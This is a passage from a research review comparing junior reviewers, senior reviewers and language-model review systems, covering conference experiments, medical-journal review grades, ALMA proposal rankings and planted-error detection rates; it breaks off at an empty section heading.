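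Some juniors had trouble taking sides when the two regular reviewers disagreed. On three papers, the junior would not commit to a view, so the organisers brought in a fourth reviewer. These juniors were experts on the papers' topics and later oversaw the final revisions, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the problem. The reviewing software also showed the other reviewers who was junior, against the organisers' wishes, which may have made it harder for the juniors to contradict them. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues recommend training juniors to take part in discussions. The ICML novices had received guidance on this and joined discussions more often than the regular reviewers, though they were also more carefully selected.

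All of this happened at conferences smaller than today's. ICML had 3,931 reviewers and area chairs in 2020 and nearly 20,000 by 2026. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) report in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* that submissions to most major AI conferences had passed 10,000 by 2025, and argue that the quality of reviews has fallen as a result. If conferences have met this growth with less experienced reviewers, and such reviewers are much worse, quality should have fallen.

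Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, looked for a decline in review quality at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language processing conferences. They measured how much each review contained, how often the reviewer asked for specific changes, and how closely the reviewer referred to the paper. The median review showed no consistent decline across conferences and years. This counts somewhat against the idea that growth has ruined reviewing, but it is weak evidence about junior reviewers. The median can hold steady while the worst reviews get worse. A review can also be detailed and specific but wrong, and language models are good at producing text that looks thorough.

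### Are junior reviewers harsher?

Shah and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores that professors, postdocs and PhD students gave at NeurIPS 2016 on any of the four criteria. Professors' average scores were lower than postdocs', but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Many researchers believe that young reviewers are the harshest, and the study quotes advice to students that junior faculty "are merciless".

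At ICML 2020, the self-nominated junior reviewers gave papers an average of 3.35 out of 6 before seeing anyone else's opinion, while the curated senior reviewers gave 3.21, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The selected novices averaged 3.34, but there were too few of them to tell whether they really differed from the curated group. At NeurIPS 2016, by contrast, the volunteers, most of them PhD students, scored clarity slightly lower than the invited reviewers did. The juniors at MSR also scored papers 0.08 points lower than the regulars, a gap that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues do not consider substantial. These conferences therefore provide little evidence that juniors score more harshly. As Stelmakh and colleagues note, juniors may still write harsher reviews, which the scores would not show.

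Junior reviewers can become harsher when they learn that a paper was previously rejected. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Prior and Prejudice*, using a second experiment within the ICML trial round. Each manuscript had a short checklist on its first page, and for a random half of the students, the checklist also mentioned that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The same 19 papers appeared in both versions, and the students did not know that this was being tested.

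The analysis covered 133 of the students. Those who read about the rejection scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30) than those who didn't know about it. They marked down quality the most, then clarity and significance. Both groups were equally confident in their scores. Of the students who read about the rejection, 20 of 65 won a place at ICML, compared with 32 of 68 in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .075).

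A drop of 0.78 can matter at a selective conference. If all of a paper's reviewers reacted this way, its average would fall by about 9 per cent of the scale. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33 (a gap of about 11 per cent of that scale). Some of the higher-scoring papers were no doubt better, so the scores alone may not explain the whole difference in acceptance.

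The experiment had no senior reviewers, so it cannot show whether juniors are more easily swayed than seniors. Seniors can also be swayed. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Nearly half changed their own scores, and all but one of those moved towards the invented ones. For conferences, Stelmakh and colleagues suggest hiding a paper's history from reviewers until they have submitted their first review, a remedy that would work for raters of any rank.

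## Does seniority predict review quality at journals and in proposal review?

Some medical journals have graded their reviews for decades, so researchers can check whether a reviewer's age, rank or training predicts the grade. Younger reviewers tend to get slightly higher grades, and academic rank makes little difference. But almost everyone in these studies was already a qualified specialist, and even the younger reviewers were much further along in their careers than the students ICML recruited. Studies of telescope and grant proposals provide evidence on less experienced reviewers and on how reviewers' knowledge of the topic matters.

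### Traits that predict an editor's grade

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where an editor grades every review from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 means unsatisfactory, 3 satisfactory, 4 superior and 5 outstanding. The analysis covers 306 reviewers, 71 per cent of those active at the journal, and the 2,856 reviews they wrote between 2002 and 2005. The reviewers had finished residency (specialist medical training) almost 16 years earlier on average, and 61 per cent were associate or full professors.

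Callaham and Tercier looked for reviewer traits that predicted an acceptable grade (3 or more) and, among acceptable reviews, an excellent one (4 or 5). They measured each effect as an odds ratio. If 80 per cent of one group's reviews are good, the odds of a good review are 4 to 1. If another group's odds are 2 to 1, the odds ratio is 2. The table gives the odds ratio for each trait, adjusted for all the others.

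| Reviewer's trait | Odds ratio for an acceptable review | Odds ratio for an excellent review |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a university-run hospital | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Has reviewed grants at a high level | 1.89 | not significant |
| Sits on a journal's editorial board | not significant | 1.79 |
| Sits on a research ethics board | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Has a degree in statistics or epidemiology | not significant (p = .09) | not significant |
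| Finished residency within the past ten years | not significant | not significant |
| Academic rank | not significant | not significant |
| Training in critical appraisal of research | not significant | not significant |
| Has led a grant-funded project | not significant | not significant |

These effects are smaller than the odds ratios suggest. If 70 per cent of other reviewers' acceptable reviews were excellent, an odds ratio of 1.79 would mean that about 81 per cent of editorial board members' acceptable reviews were. Callaham and Tercier also tested how well all the traits together could sort reviews. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, their model identified the acceptable one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given one excellent and one satisfactory review, it identified the excellent one 53 per cent of the time. Those figures seem low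 beside the odds ratios, since the hospital effect alone should give nearly 60 per cent, but even 60 per cent would not help an editor much.

Before adjustment, reviewers within ten years of residency had better odds of writing an acceptable review (odds ratio 1.66) and an excellent one (1.31). An odds ratio of 1.31 would raise a group's share of excellent reviews from 72 per cent to about 77. Neither effect held after adjustment, but the study's abstract still lists youth as a significant predictor. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), written by the editors of the journal that published the study, repeats the claim.

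Other journals provide better evidence that youth helps. Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, studied 201 reviewers at a journal of internal medicine, of whom 43 per cent wrote good reviews. Reviewers had an 87 per cent chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, were well known to the editor and did not know who the authors were, and a 7 per cent chance if none of these applied. But according to Callaham and Tercier, only 4 per cent of the reviewers had all four characteristics. Assistant professors and fellows wrote good reviews more often than full professors (51 per cent against 37), though the trend across ranks could be due to chance (p = .11).

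Callaham and Tercier also describe a study by Black and colleagues (1998) of reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Reviewers under 40 and those with training in epidemiology or statistics got better grades, but these traits explained only 2 per cent of the variance. Academic post, publishing record and editorial board membership did not predict the grade. At a radiology journal, Kliewer and colleagues found that grades fell with age, most steeply at about 60, and had no significant link with rank or years of reviewing. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, reviewers with both high rank and a reputation as leaders gave the worst results and turned down the most invitations.

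*Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (Kulstad, 2007), a letter about the *Annals* study, suggested that younger reviewers might simply have more time. The evidence for this is weak. At the *BMJ*, the time reviewers reported spending did not predict quality, and in the data from Evans and colleagues it did so only before adjustment for other traits. However, reviewers may misremember how long a review took, and those who know the topic may get more done in an hour than those who don't.

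Seniority may affect how reviewers judge manuscripts even where it does not improve the grades their reviews receive. Kliewer, DeLong and colleagues (2004), in *Peer review at the American Journal of Roentgenology*, found that older and higher-ranked reviewers tended to consider manuscripts less important. Review grades cannot show whether these reviewers were too dismissive or more often recognised that a result was already known.

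### The same reviewers over 14 years

Comparing younger and older reviewers at a single point in time mixes the effect of experience with differences between generations. Callaham and McCulloch avoided this by following about 1,500 individual reviewers at *Annals* from 1994 to 2008, using almost 15,000 graded reviews. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) reports that grades fell for 92 per cent of the reviewers.

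Davis (2011), in *That Certain Age*, reports that reviewers' grades fell slowly, by an average of 0.04 points a year. At that rate, a reviewer's grade would take 12.5 years to fall half a point, the size of change that earlier work had found to matter to an editor. Reviewers with above-average grades declined at about half the rate of the others. The journal's average stayed level because new reviewers started with higher grades than the people they replaced.

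Some of this decline may be a statistical artefact. *Annals* sends more papers to reviewers with good grades, so those who stay will include some whose first few grades were lucky and whose later grades will tend to fall. Selection can also hide a decline, because the journal gradually stops using reviewers who do badly. The senior reviewers it still used in 2005 were those who had done well enough to be kept. Callaham, who edited the journal, told a 2009 congress that its close monitoring probably made it a best case, according to Science News' *Peer review*.

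Callaham and McCulloch suggest several causes, including ageing, outdated knowledge, boredom and competing work. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Callaham wrote that he thought motivation was the main one. He still reviewed occasionally, but would no longer explain his concerns in as much detail. He also noted that reviewers very rarely asked for the permission they needed to delegate a review. Ghostwriting is common, so trainees probably wrote some of the "senior" reviews.

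If motivation is the main cause, lower grades don't necessarily mean worse judgement. A reader of Davis's article gave the example of a brilliant senior researcher who correctly dismisses a paper in one line and gets a poor grade. The cause matters when choosing between senior and junior raters for a new task, because a senior expert with pay and protected time might do much better than the same person reviewing as an unpaid chore. Callaham and McCulloch argue that it makes no difference to editors and authors, who receive a less rigorous review either way.

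### Weak predictors in a screened pool

Variance measures how widely grades spread around their average. Suppose reviewers fall into two equally large groups, and the difference between the groups' average grades accounts for 2 per cent of the variance. The averages would be about 0.29 standard deviations apart, or a quarter of a point on the *Annals* scale. If an editor took one reviewer from each group, the one from the better group would write the better review about 58 per cent of the time. An editor with thousands of reviews to assign might gain a little from using this difference, but it would barely help predict how well a particular reviewer would do.

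Part of the remaining 98 per cent cannot be predicted, because editors grade inconsistently and some papers may suit a reviewer better than others. Age and training therefore explain somewhat more than 2 per cent of the lasting differences between reviewers, but probably not much more.

Restriction of range is a bigger obstacle to concluding that expertise is unimportant. Journals mostly invite reviewers who already have plenty of expertise, and a trait that barely varies within a group cannot explain many of the differences between its members.

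Suppose that each extra point on a knowledge scale raises a review's grade by 0.4, and that everything else affecting grades has a combined standard deviation of 0.7. In a group running from first-year students to leading specialists, knowledge might have a standard deviation of 2.5. It would then contribute a variance of (0.4 × 2.5)² = 1, against 0.7² = 0.49 from everything else, and explain 67 per cent of the variance in grades. Among the specialists whom a journal invites, the standard deviation of knowledge might be only 0.25. Knowledge would then contribute (0.4 × 0.25)² = 0.01 and explain 2 per cent, even though each point would still raise the grade by 0.4.

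The reviewers in the *Annals* study came from a group like the second one. None were new to the journal, which stops using people who regularly get a 1 or 2, and only 7 per cent of their reviews were unsatisfactory. One guess, from the Harvard IQSS blog post *Who makes a good peer reviewer*, is that nearly everyone such a journal might ask has enough intelligence and training to write a good review. If so, extra training would make little difference, but it doesn't follow that someone with no training would write a good review.

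This objection is weaker for seniority itself, because the *Annals* reviewers varied widely in rank, from recently qualified specialists to full professors. Rank still did not predict the grade. Unless the screening hid a real effect, an editor choosing among qualified people has little reason to prefer the professor. But "young" in that study meant up to ten years after residency. Replacing a senior expert with a second-year PhD student is a much bigger change than any of these journals tested.

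### Students and senior astronomers at ALMA

The ALMA observatory in Chile comes closer to that change. Until 2019, panels made up mostly of senior astronomers ranked the proposals to use its telescopes. In 2021 ALMA moved most proposals to distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each team nominates a member, who may be a student or postdoc, to rank ten other proposals and comment on them. If that person does not submit the reviews, ALMA rejects the team's proposal. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, report that this system uses about 1,100 reviewers a year, up from about 150 under the panels, and that they write some 16,000 reviews.

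At first ALMA asked applicants to rate the comments they received. Applicants rated 22 per cent of comments very helpful, 49 per cent somewhat helpful, 27 per cent inaccurate or unhelpful, and 2 per cent unprofessional. But they tended to prefer comments from reviewers who had ranked their proposals well, much as authors at NeurIPS preferred favourable reviews.

For the 2025 round, Carpenter and Corvillón therefore asked reviewers to grade comments that others had written on the same proposals. The graders could not see the ranks or who had written the comments. In 3,420 evaluations, they graded 54 per cent of the reviews as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low. Reviews by students, postdocs and senior researchers received similar grades. Grades also hardly differed between reviewers who described the topic as their own field and those who reported little or no knowledge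 of it.

Only 21 per cent of eligible reviewers took part in the survey, and they were more engaged than the rest, writing longer comments and revising their rankings more often. Carpenter and Corvillón say it is unclear how this might have affected the results. The graders had read the proposals themselves and were instructed to mark a review down for significant errors. But high quality was defined mostly as clear, specific and constructive feedback, so a grader who knew little about the topic could easily have given a mistaken review a high grade.

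The rankings provide a separate check because they show what reviewers concluded, not how well they wrote. Carpenter and Corvillón took pairs of proposals that the same two people had ranked and counted how often both put them in the same order. For every combination of career stages, reviewers agreed on between 55.7 and 56.9 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was lowest between students and the most senior reviewers, but only by about one percentage point.

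When agreement is this low, a small difference in agreement can reflect a slightly larger difference in accuracy. If each pair of proposals has a correct order, all pairs are equally hard, and reviewers err independently, then two senior reviewers who agree 56.9 per cent of the time must each be right about 69 per cent of the time. A student who agrees with them 55.7 per cent of the time would be right about 65 per cent of the time. ALMA averages ten rankings for each proposal, which would remove much of that difference. But the calculation fails if senior reviewers share the same mistakes, and nobody has measured which proposals would have led to the best science.

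ALMA's old panels agreed no better before they met. Their members put pairs of proposals in the same order about 56 to 57 per cent of the time before discussion, and 63 to 71 per cent of the time after it. Discussion may have corrected errors, or junior members may have given way to senior ones. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities when it introduced distributed review, so comparing the two systems can't isolate the effect of bringing in students.

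### Knowledge of the topic in grant review

ALMA's reviewers judged their own expertise, and the survey tested only whether it improved their comments. Expertise could still help them choose the right proposals. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined that question at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that evaluators were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area, but also more biased. In an earlier draft, Li (2013) described the bias as favouring those projects.

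A reviewer's knowledge of her own area and her bias toward it affect funding differently. If she adds half a point to every proposal from her area, the bonus doesn't change how those proposals rank against each other, and her knowledge helps her rank them correctly. But the bonus can put a mediocre proposal from her area ahead of a better one from another area. In Li's published results, the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so replacing insiders with impartial outsiders could make funding decisions worse.

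Bias can also do damage that a comparison of funded projects would not show. In *When the experts are biased*, Li told Love that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications.

Closeness to a topic does not always make reviewers generous. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment, evidently the one by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in which reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, perhaps because they saw more of the weaknesses. At the NIH, loyalty to a field or to particular colleagues may have outweighed this effect, but neither result proves that explanation.

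Li's result also suggests that ALMA's survey missed part of what expertise contributes. Reviewers who know a field may be better at choosing between proposals even if their comments are no better than anyone else's. A PhD student can have this knowledge too, but may also have picked up the preferences of their supervisor's laboratory.

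## Which errors do human reviewers and language models catch?

Planted-error studies measure how often reviewers miss serious mistakes, which editors' grades and agreement between reviewers cannot show. Researchers insert errors into a paper and count how many each review identifies. In such studies at medical journals, reviewers found about a third of the major errors or fewer. In 2026, the best language models found roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the errors in tests built for them. But the people and the models read different papers with different kinds of error, so these figures do not show that the models are better reviewers.

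Such a test measures sensitivity per error rather than per paper. False alarms are harder to measure because the original paper usually has flaws of its own. A comment that doesn't match a planted error may be a false alarm or a real discovery, and an expert has to check which.

A planted mistake also has to be a real mistake. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had one language model alter papers and another discard the harmless changes, then checked 40 of the remaining changes by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 harmless and 5 unclear. Readers must also be able to find the mistake, and they can't if researchers change a number everywhere it appears, because the paper stays consistent. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, therefore left contradicting evidence in each paper, such as a speed-up of 2.5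 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results. Errors like this are easy to plant and to score, but a real paper can be wrong without contradicting itself.

Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, points out that the errors AI systems miss could be the most common and most important ones, in which case a high detection rate would mean little.

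### Human reviewers at medical journals

In 1998, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which grades every review, tested its reviewers with an invented manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. Baxt and colleagues sent it to 262 people, 203 of whom reviewed it, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013). The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68 per cent failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

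Editors' grades of reviewers partly predict who finds errors. Among 124 people who reviewed a fictitious manuscript, a reviewer's average grade correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws he or she reported, so more than 70 per cent of the variation remains unexplained.

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports changed that number significantly. But hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, so two groups can find about the same number of faults but differ in how often they recommend rejection.

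The largest of these tests, at the *BMJ*, was also a trial of reviewer training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed what the 607 reviewers in the same trial found. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, and each paper had nine major and five minor errors of method.

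On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, or 29 per cent of the total. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives the standard deviation as 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had noticed each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were probably much better than others or tried much harder.

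Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial allocated patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Schroter and colleagues say editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors about the study's context. The counts may understate how many errors reviewers could detect, because a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight errors.

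Training helped reviewers slightly for a while. On the second paper, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, a difference of about one error in nine. On the third paper, six months later, Schroter and colleagues could no longer detect a benefit. The average across all groups rose from 2.71 to 3.0, so the gap seems to have closed because the untrained reviewers found more errors, perhaps because those in the third paper were easier for them. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles reviews of medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

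Reviewers may also look harder for errors when a study finds no effect. In another experiment, they found more errors in an invented manuscript that reported no effect than in an otherwise identical version with a positive result. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, although the methods sections were the same.

The main results of these studies do not separate senior from junior reviewers. The journals already trusted all these reviewers, so the detection rates describe qualified specialists. A second-year student might find fewer errors, or might find more if less busy.

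### What language models find

Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. These numbers depend heavily on the difficulty of the errors Litvak chose. His first set was so easy that it did not distinguish between the models, and he replaced it with subtler errors.

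Nguyen and colleagues tested six models in several reviewing programs, on papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. GPT-5.5 did best in OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the University of Chicago, where Nguyen also works. The program reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. This combination found 71.6 per cent of the planted errors. It caught 85 per cent of the mistakes in experimental design or analysis, 83 per cent of the false claims and about 70 per cent of the faults in reasoning, but only 47 per cent of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

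In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between the methods and the results, and were graded at three levels from subtle to blatant. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which runs code to check calculations and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the author's claims. Skepthical found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 77 per cent in machine learning. GPT-5.5, working alone from a 978-line set of instructions, found 61 and 81 per cent respectively. Two small open models that their developers had trained for reviewing found less than 3 per cent.

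Misused citations were the hardest type of error to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical caught 47 per cent of them, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers too, but according to the logs it never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, and Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models had already learned more of that literature. If so, an AI reviewer's citation checks will be least reliable in fields whose literature it has learned least, which are also the fields where a junior rater relying on it would most need those checks.

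Models perform worst when tested on errors of reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered the research logic of nearly 150 full papers and found that automatic reviewers mostly missed the faults. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a reviewing agent to record each claim and check it against the rest of the paper. They report that it caught 27 per cent of these errors, compared with 21 per cent for the best alternative. None of the alternatives was as strong as GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how much better a newer model would do.

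Alharbi tested two older open models on 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. When asked for an ordinary review, they detected 12 per cent of 145 planted errors but none of the reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised the detection rate to 22 per cent. The models missed more errors when they were given the paper's figures, and half of the reviews they wrote without seeing the figures described them anyway.

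### Errors of omission

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one case, he deleted a paper's statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all measures, experimental conditions and excluded data. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but none of the systems raised this possibility.

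An inserted mistake usually clashes with something else in the paper, but a deletion may not, so to spot one the reader has to know what that type of paper should contain. Other deletions in Litvak's test removed a required statistical step or the explanation of how the authors calculated their main measure. He believes a careful reviewer would ask about the missing disclosures, but he did not test any human reviewers. Medical journals use checklists of required details partly to address such gaps.

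The problem matters for research by AI agents, which can run many experiments and write up only one. Chen and colleagues disclosed that they had picked their winning method from many attempts. If they had not disclosed this, the paper would have read just as smoothly, and a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect that the score was too high.

### Pooling several reviewers

Reviewers who each miss most errors can still do well together if they miss different ones. Three reviewers who each find 29 per cent of errors, the average at the *BMJ*, each miss 71 per cent. If they miss errors independently, all three miss 36 per cent (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71), so together they find 64 per cent. Independence would therefore strengthen the case for replacing one excellent senior rater with three ordinary junior ones.

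Groups of real reviewers will find fewer errors than independence predicts, because some errors are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that 60 per cent of reviewers notice each of three easy errors in a paper, and 13 per cent notice each of six hard ones. The average reviewer finds 29 per cent of the nine errors, but three reviewers together find only 54 per cent, since they mostly find the same easy ones. Ten reviewers would find 83 per cent, instead of the 97 per cent that independence predicts.

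Litvak's results depart much further from independence. His eleven systems had individual miss rates of between 29 and 70 per cent. If their misses were independent, the chance of all eleven missing the same error would be about 0.00015, so they should jointly have missed about 0.015 of 100 errors. They missed seven. For the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran inside OpenAIReview, independent misses would have left less than 1 per cent of the errors undiscovered, but 16.7 per cent remained. Some of those may not have been real errors, since the hand check could confirm only 33 of 40, but the misses are still clearly correlated.

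Pooling still raised detection from 71 to 93 errors in Litvak's test. Most of the gain came from combining different models. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, although Litvak did not try settings that would make its answers vary more. The human equivalent would probably be to choose raters with different training and interests instead of three students from the same laboratory. If all the raters rely on the same language model, they may all miss the errors it misses.

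Pooling systems also produces many comments that someone has to read. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made 51 per paper in its best run, and about seven of those matched planted errors. Experts have to spend time checking the rest, although pooling was meant to save their time.

### False alarms

Litvak did not measure how many of those other comments were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues tried to measure this by giving each system the same papers without the planted errors. They checked its comments with a panel of language models and, for numbers and mathematics, with software. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of a system's comments that these checks found clearly false, was below 9 per cent in astrophysics for every system except the two small open models. In machine learning it was below 10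 per cent for most systems, but between 11.5 and 22.7 per cent for the three models that worked alone from the long instructions.

Comments on mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, 30 per cent of mathematical comments were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning, compared with 3 per cent of comments on general matters. A junior rater who cannot follow a proof would struggle to tell which mathematical comments are correct.

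The low overall false-alarm rates need some caution because the procedure set aside vague complaints at the start and did not count ambiguous ones as false. Skepthical's rate was only 3 to 4 per cent, but Zubeldia and colleagues checked every system's mathematical comments with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured it. No human checked the verdicts on false alarms.

A rater can make few false comments and still have low specificity, which is the share of sound papers it leaves unflagged. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Only about three of the comments were clearly false, but a filter that rejected every paper with a comment would probably have rejected almost all of the papers.

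Using such a system as a filter therefore requires separating serious comments from minor ones, or at least counting the comments. Nguyen and colleagues counted comments on a different set of papers, from ICLR and NeurIPS. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made an average of 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. When a weak paper was compared with a strong one, the weak paper had more comments 83 per cent of the time. But the strong papers included highly cited or prize-winning work and the weak ones were mostly rejected, so ordinary papers would be harder to sort. The papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned in training which ones became famous.

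Nguyen and colleagues also put OpenAIReview online, where authors liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments and classed 39 per cent as false alarms, 17 per cent as trivial and 15 per cent as asking for unreasonable detail. It judged that another 22 per cent were correct but the author had dismissed them. Users voted on only 2.5 per cent of the comments they saw, so these votes are a poor guide to the overall rate of false alarms.

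### Why detection rates differ so much

The studies report error-detection rates from almost zero to 81 per cent. Much of this range comes from the choice of model and instructions. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. With the long instructions, Gemini's rate rose to 37.3 per cent. Claude Code's rate rose by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning, because the instructions led it to write programs to check the numbers instead of just reading the paper and replying.

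GPT-5.5 took part in three of the studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs with the model held fixed.

| Study | Papers | How GPT-5.5 worked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, from eight fields | One prompt for the whole paper | 59.8% |
| | | Passage by passage in OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | No extra reasoning | 66% |
| | | High reasoning effort | 71% |
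| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, astrophysics | One-sentence prompt | 60.5% |
| | | Long instructions | 61.3% |
| | 15, machine learning | One-sentence prompt | 63.9% |
| | | Long instructions | 81.1% |

These rates are surprisingly close for tests on such different papers. GPT-5.5 may catch about two thirds of the errors in a paper, but the tests also used similar methods. Language models helped to create the errors and judged whether a review had identified them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may plant the kinds of mistake that other models notice easily. A test with errors written by experts could give a much lower figure.

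The length of the review matters too. Reviewer3 caught only 27 per cent of the errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. They suggest this is partly because it picks out a few important points instead of listing everything. A senior reviewer who writes half a page on a paper's main weakness would do badly in these tests for the same reason.

This is one of several problems with comparing the *BMJ* reviewers' 29 per cent with GPT-5.5's 71. The *BMJ* figure covers only major errors of method, such as biased randomisation, while the subtlest errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted include typos. The *BMJ* reviewers were also writing reports for an editor rather than compiling lists of errors, and they were reviewing medical papers in the early 2000s rather than papers about machine learning.

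### Junior reviewers, senior reviewers and models on the same papers

None of these studies gave the same planted errors to junior researchers, senior researchers and language models. The medical trials predate such models, and the recent tests measured how many planted errors models caught but not how many human reviewers would catch. No planted-error study therefore shows whether a student, alone or with a model, catches as many errors as a professor.

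The closest comparison uses real papers with no planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with the official human reviews of 70 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper received comments from both the human reviewers and the AI systems, and almost 15 others received comments only from the systems. The human reviewers raised about 9 concerns per paper that no system raised, typically about the paper's scope, novelty or motivation. They wrote 39 per cent of all the comments but 80 per cent of those about novelty or the paper as a whole.

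Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the human or AI comments were right. They also did not separate the human reviewers by seniority, and many reviewers at these conferences are students. If students raised concerns about novelty as often as professors did, a student with an AI system could cover most of what the reviews contained, but if those concerns came mainly from professors, the student would be adding the kinds of comments that AI systems already make.

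## Can checklists, training or mentoring make up for inexperience?

Both newcomers to a field and language models are likely to overlook what a paper leaves out. Raters can use a checklist to see what should be there as they read, while training and mentoring are meant to teach them this beforehand. Medical journals have tested all three, with mostly disappointing results. The exceptions are cases in which one person only had to answer a short list of specific questions.

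### First-time reviewers with a guided checklist

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Almost 90 per cent were physicians, and about two thirds had some training in appraising trials. Each checked one manuscript, in the version first submitted to one of 24 medical journals.

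Participants in the study by Chauvin and colleagues used COBPeer, an online tool based on CONSORT, the standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The tool covers eight CONSORT domains, such as how the researchers randomised patients, who knew which treatment each patient got, and what harms occurred. The user marks specific points within each domain as reported or missing, and a single missing point makes the whole domain incomplete. For a ninth domain, the user checks the public trial register to see whether the authors have switched the trial's primary outcome (the main result it was set up to measure). The participants first practised on extracts from published trials and received an explanation after each answer. Chauvin and colleagues asked them to spend at most 30 minutes on the manuscript.

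Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who extract and combine the results of many trials, provided the reference standard. They counted a domain as incomplete only if the gap would seriously hinder a systematic review. Chauvin and colleagues also checked whether any of the journals' original peer reviewers had complained about each domain.

The early-career researchers correctly classified an average of 6.39 of the nine domains, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviews. Of the 421 faults the experts identified across all the manuscripts, the early-career researchers found 352 and the journals' reviewers found 80. Of the 650 domains the experts considered adequate, the early-career researchers wrongly flagged 241 and the journals' reviewers 131.

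A rater who never flagged anything would have scored 5.46, better than the journals' reviewers. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.43 between the early-career researchers and the experts, and about zero between the journals' reviews and the experts.

### How much a flag is worth

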